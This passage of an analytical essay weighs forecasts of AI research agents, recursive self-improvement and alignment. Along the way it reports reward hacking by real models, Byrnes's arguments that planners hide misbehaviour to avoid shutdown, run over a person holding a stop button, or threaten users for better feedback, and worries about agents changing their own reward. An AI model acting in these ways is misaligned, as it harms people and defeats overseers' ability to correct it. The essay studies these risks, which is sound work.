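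### Four explanations

One explanation for these results is that developers haven't trained models on the right tasks. A six-day research project that ends with an expert's review is slow and expensive to score even once, so it is poorly suited to RL. An agent trained mostly on shorter tasks might well rush through its exploration in a few hours and stop with money left over. This explanation fits the agents' poor use of time and credit very well, and it implies that training on longer projects would fix much of the problem. It fits Epoch's test less well, because a training method can be scored and the agents had plenty of practice at similar engineering.

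Poor memory could explain why the agents drifted from their instructions. In the Fermat project, the software kept a graph of which theorems depended on which, and agents used it to decide what to prove next. Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful with memory loss over long runs. Such notes work well in mathematics because a proved lemma stays proved. In most research, a note such as "this approach looks weak" may be wrong, and then everything built on it has to change. Better notes would probably have kept the papers to the right length, but it's not clear they would have made the agents more ambitious, since the agents gave up their best ideas on the first day.

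A third possibility is that agents can't tell good work from bad. The inflated write-ups in Epoch's test support this, but the agents in the NeurIPS experiment made poor use of accurate criticism of their papers, and they were better at reviewing than at research. Many people can likewise see that a film is boring without knowing how to fix it.

Byrnes blames the learning algorithm. He thinks an agent with fixed weights can't build up a deep understanding of a new question over six days, so it falls back on what it already knows. He would expect the agents' uncreative responses to months' worth of reviewing compressed into a few days, but not the Riemann proof. The proof required Claude to reason well about objects that nobody had combined in this way before, although Alpöge was there to choose the direction and the Lean checker could reject any step that failed.

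These explanations can all be partly true. Training gaps and bad notes account for the clumsy failures, such as unspent credit and overlong papers, and engineers know how to work on both. It is harder to explain why agents fail to find a better idea after a fair rejection. That failure would also hurt a founder most, because investors and customers point out problems with a product far more often than they suggest what to build.

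### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the study of the two rejected papers, which gives a reason to expect such a gap. An agent can improve a score by trying small changes and keeping those that help, but it can't use that method to choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that it should start again.

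However, a gap can grow while both sides improve. If models went from 40 to 95 percent on checkable tasks and from 10 to 40 percent on open-ended ones, the gap would widen from 30 points to 55, but their score on open-ended tasks would still have quadrupled. Something like this may be happening. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI in February, it failed all of them, and he expected that to change only by the end of the decade. By October, the best models were meeting about two-thirds of the criteria on Epoch's wider set of tasks. The tasks and scoring differ, so the two results can't give a rate of progress, but they suggest there has been some. The evaluation group METR reached a similar view of AI research skills in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these skills are getting harder to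 measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a bolder reply. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, models could stay poor at open-ended work for a while and still help to build successors that are good at it. Epoch's test is the most direct evidence on this, because inventing a training method is the kind of testable AI research he means. Agents got 15 percent of the way, but they came from the summer, before the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis. The newer agents that Epoch tried had already been exposed to descriptions of SDPO, so their better scores don't show whether they would have invented it.

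## What each view predicts about future agents

If AI systems learn to invent training methods, they can help build their own successors, and progress may speed up sharply. The main views differ on whether language models will learn to invent such methods, and on how agents with that ability will treat people.

### Four forecasts

Byrnes makes the most specific forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that someone will invent a brain-like kind of AI, probably 5 to 25 years after 2025. It would think about as well and as fast as a person, and could be trained from scratch on one gaming graphics card. He expects that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in almost every field. He thinks this would take at most about two years, which is how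 long fifteen researchers would need to do 30 person-years of work. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models.

Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new learner would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they would finish in about 23 days. If that is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a learner. But the estimate rests largely on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

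He expects a short gap between impressive and superintelligent AI, partly because he believes intelligence has a simple core and partly because of how he thinks the new AI would learn. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating people, but a brain-like learner would start with nothing, as AlphaZero did, so most of the work would come before anyone found it useful. Engineers could then make it bigger and faster and run a million copies.

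A commenter below the essay gives good reasons to expect a slower change. Researchers will have a weak, inefficient version of the new method before they have an efficient one, and they will probably run it on huge clusters of chips and combine it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, but this makes its progress look more sudden than it was. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation if designers choose the best program for each computing budget. Byrnes replies to arguments like this by asking what obstacle would hold everyone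 up for years, and the inefficiency of early versions seems a plausible answer.

Byrnes changed his wording, but not his main forecast, in a February 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. He now says that language models will never match a brain in some abilities. He has stopped saying that they will plateau, because even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much the models could already do, but he still expected a new kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two.

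This makes his view harder to test, because almost any progress by language models is compatible with it. But he did offer some specific guesses. He thinks that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would. He also thinks a language model given a month to practise controlling an oddly shaped robot body with a joystick, without RL, would do it badly.

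Those who think language models are enough expect continuous progress that takes a lot of computing power. Liron expects language models to cause mass unemployment within a few years, followed by a period when people are still fairly safe and, later, by runaway self-improvement. Byrnes expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job loss, and would bet against language models replacing 80 percent of salaried jobs. If they did so without a new kind of learner, that would be strong evidence against his view. He declined to commit to a particular level of unemployment, however.

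Researchers who build world models expect the first gains in robots and other physical tasks. Byrnes also thinks an early version of his new kind of AI might make money in robotics, so better robots alone wouldn't favor their view over his.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan forecast AI's effects on society more than its abilities. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a hospital might buy an excellent diagnostic system and then spend years working out who is responsible for its mistakes.

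| View | What comes first | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A new kind of learner, then superintelligence within about two years | A discovery that needs little computing power |
| Language models are enough | Agents that do longer and longer tasks | Computing power and AI's help with research |
| World models | Better robots | How well agents learn to predict the physical world |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Better AI, with slower effects on society | Human and organisational change |

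### Is progress speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

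The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated speed-up of 1.9 times on this index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 estimate may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

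METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, since a fifth of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

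Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One likely bottleneck is choosing what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees start with tasks like fixing a broken export button, move on to diagnosing a slow network, and eventually decide what their team should build next quarter. Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps in both engineering and research. METR's estimate covers well-specified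 tasks, so it provides little evidence that these gaps are closing at the same speed.

The acceleration may also have more than one cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models trained with RL. Two separate straight lines fitted best. This looks more like a single jump in speed from a new training method than like self-improvement, which should make the curve keep getting steeper. But a few years of data may not be enough to tell the two apart.

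Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the recovery of its Gemini models, as DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026) reports. The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. If ideas were getting harder to find and human work alone now produced only 60 percent of the old rate of progress, AI could supply the other 40 percent, keeping the total the same. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up. But I would give the October report more weight, because it was less flattering to the company, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a success three months after the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

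The METR result favours the forecast that language models will keep improving and increasingly help improve themselves. It also counts against Byrnes's prediction that they would help researchers only as search engines and programming libraries do, unless such tools can nearly double the speed of a whole laboratory. It doesn't refute his main forecast, because a new kind of learner could still appear. He compares language models to aeroplanes and the new kind to rockets, since a rocket's heat shield doesn't improve aeroplanes. If he is right, measurements of language models' progress wouldn't show that the new learner was coming.

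DeepMind's October report fits Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on people and organisations better, since it suggests that more capable AI doesn't automatically make a laboratory progress faster. But their forecast is mainly about AI's effects on the rest of society, and neither laboratory's rate of progress tests that. Neither result is much evidence for or against world models.

### Why planners may be ruthless

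Almost any random series of actions would fail to build a company, so a successful agent needs a way to find the rare ones that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that only two methods do this well in practice. An agent can imitate people who have done similar things, or it can choose actions for their consequences, as in RL or planning. He thinks the second method produces ruthless agents unless programmers find a way to prevent it.

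Liron describes a toy example by Jaan Tallinn in which a robot earns points for moving boxes to a finish line while a person holds a stop button. Suppose the boxes are worth 10 points, the person has a 30 percent chance of stopping the robot, and running the person over loses 1 point in wasted time. Carrying on normally is then worth 7 points on average, and running the person over is worth 9. A planner that considers only points will run the person over, even without any dislike of people, because the score gives their safety no value. A model that imitated people would start from what they usually do when someone is in the way, which is to go round them.

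Real RL agents have found harmless versions of the same kind of solution. Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes an agent that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It got a high score by driving in circles while on fire, because the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. Programmers can fix this by changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects such fixes to work for quite a while, then to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee them. An agent that expects to be switched off for misbehaving may hide the misbehaviour.

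A perfect reward function wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an agent chooses its plans using its critic's predictions, which may be wrong in new situations. People avoid addictive drugs they have never tried because they expect to regret taking them, even though their brains would find the drugs rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. That is sensible for them, but a programmer would worry about an AI agent that similarly changed its own reward.

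Byrnes thinks language models are mostly different because they get most of their abilities by imitating people, who aren't usually ruthless. In the interview, he cited evidence that answers a model gives on its first try after RL were usually among the base model's first thousand tries. Choosing one answer in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, which is tiny compared with what pretraining supplies. However, the evidence he cited comes from small models.

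He doesn't think this will keep future language models safe. If they keep relying on imitation, he expects them to fall short of superintelligence and someone to build a different kind of AI that reaches it. If they become superintelligent, they will have to keep changing their weights as they invent new fields, with no human examples to imitate. He thinks only a test based on results can determine for long which changes to keep. The longer they learn this way, the less the original human text will influence them.

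Cursor's coding model and Claude Fable both gamed their scores, which is some evidence for the direction of this argument. But cheating on a test is much less extreme than not caring whether people live or die. Byrnes agrees that humans are an important exception to the general rule. He thinks the brain also chooses actions through RL and planning, yet most people care about others because evolution gave them social instincts. He is trying to find out how those instincts work so that programmers can build something similar.

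### Can rewards adapt to feedback?

Silver and Sutton have proposed a way to keep an agent's goals in line with its user's. A neural network would select measurements from the world based on what the user wanted and combine them into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. The agent would learn mostly from plentiful measurements, while a small amount of human feedback would correct which ones were used.

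Silver has applied the idea to a thought experiment about an AI that covers the world with paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would notice people's distress when it made too many paperclips, and adapt. He adds that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

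Byrnes replies that a capable agent could exploit every part of this reward. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise, and it could get better feedback by threatening the user. Reweighting the measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something terrible when an agent pursues it hard enough. Rewarding the agent only for the next hour's results might reduce the danger, but the agent would then lose much of the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

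This is a strong objection to the proposal as Silver and Sutton describe it, since they don't explain why the agent would value honest feedback more than forced feedback. It is weaker against agents that can't yet deceive or overpower the people correcting them, because a user who notices the paint shaker can change the reward, much as Silver suggests. Adaptive rewards might therefore work well for years and make a lot of money before becoming dangerous.

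One commenter hopes the problem will partly solve itself, because companies may have to stop agents from gaming their rewards before they can make them extremely capable. An agent that fakes its test results is a poor programmer, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Byrnes agrees that they will probably fix flagrant lying and cheating. He worries about misbehaviour that developers can't see and customers don't complain about.

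### Keeping a good character while learning

The best reply to Byrnes comes from a commenter on his essay about ruthlessness, who suggests that if language models go on learning, developers could keep training their character for as long as the models are in use, and could have them check new lessons against their existing values. Similarly, a doctor who learns to run a hospital more efficiently may still notice that a new policy harms patients, and reject it even though it meets the target.

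Suppose each round of learning replaces 5 percent of whatever determines a model's behaviour. After 100 rounds, only about 0.6 percent of the original influence would remain, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006. Byrnes fears this dilution. But if character training made up a fifth of every round, it would keep supplying about a fifth of the influence, however long the learning went on. That might not be enough, because the other four-fifths could reward the model for finding ways around its character. Still, the reply shows that dilution isn't inevitable. The commenter thinks such methods would more likely than not produce well-behaved AI, but is less confident about superintelligence.

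Byrnes asks what would supply the right answers for this training once a model worked in fields that no person understood. A model that judged its own character could gradually lower its standards without detecting the change. Nobody in the discussion fully answers the question, but developers wouldn't need a complete answer at the start if progress were gradual. They could watch how each generation of agents behaved after months of learning and change the training before the next one.

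How dangerous these agents would be therefore depends heavily on the speed of progress. Gradual progress would give developers many chances to find and correct bad behaviour while agents were still too weak to hide it well. Developers might get very few chances if Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could become superintelligent within two years of first looking impressive. Even at the current pace, it can be hard to tell how advanced a laboratory's models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
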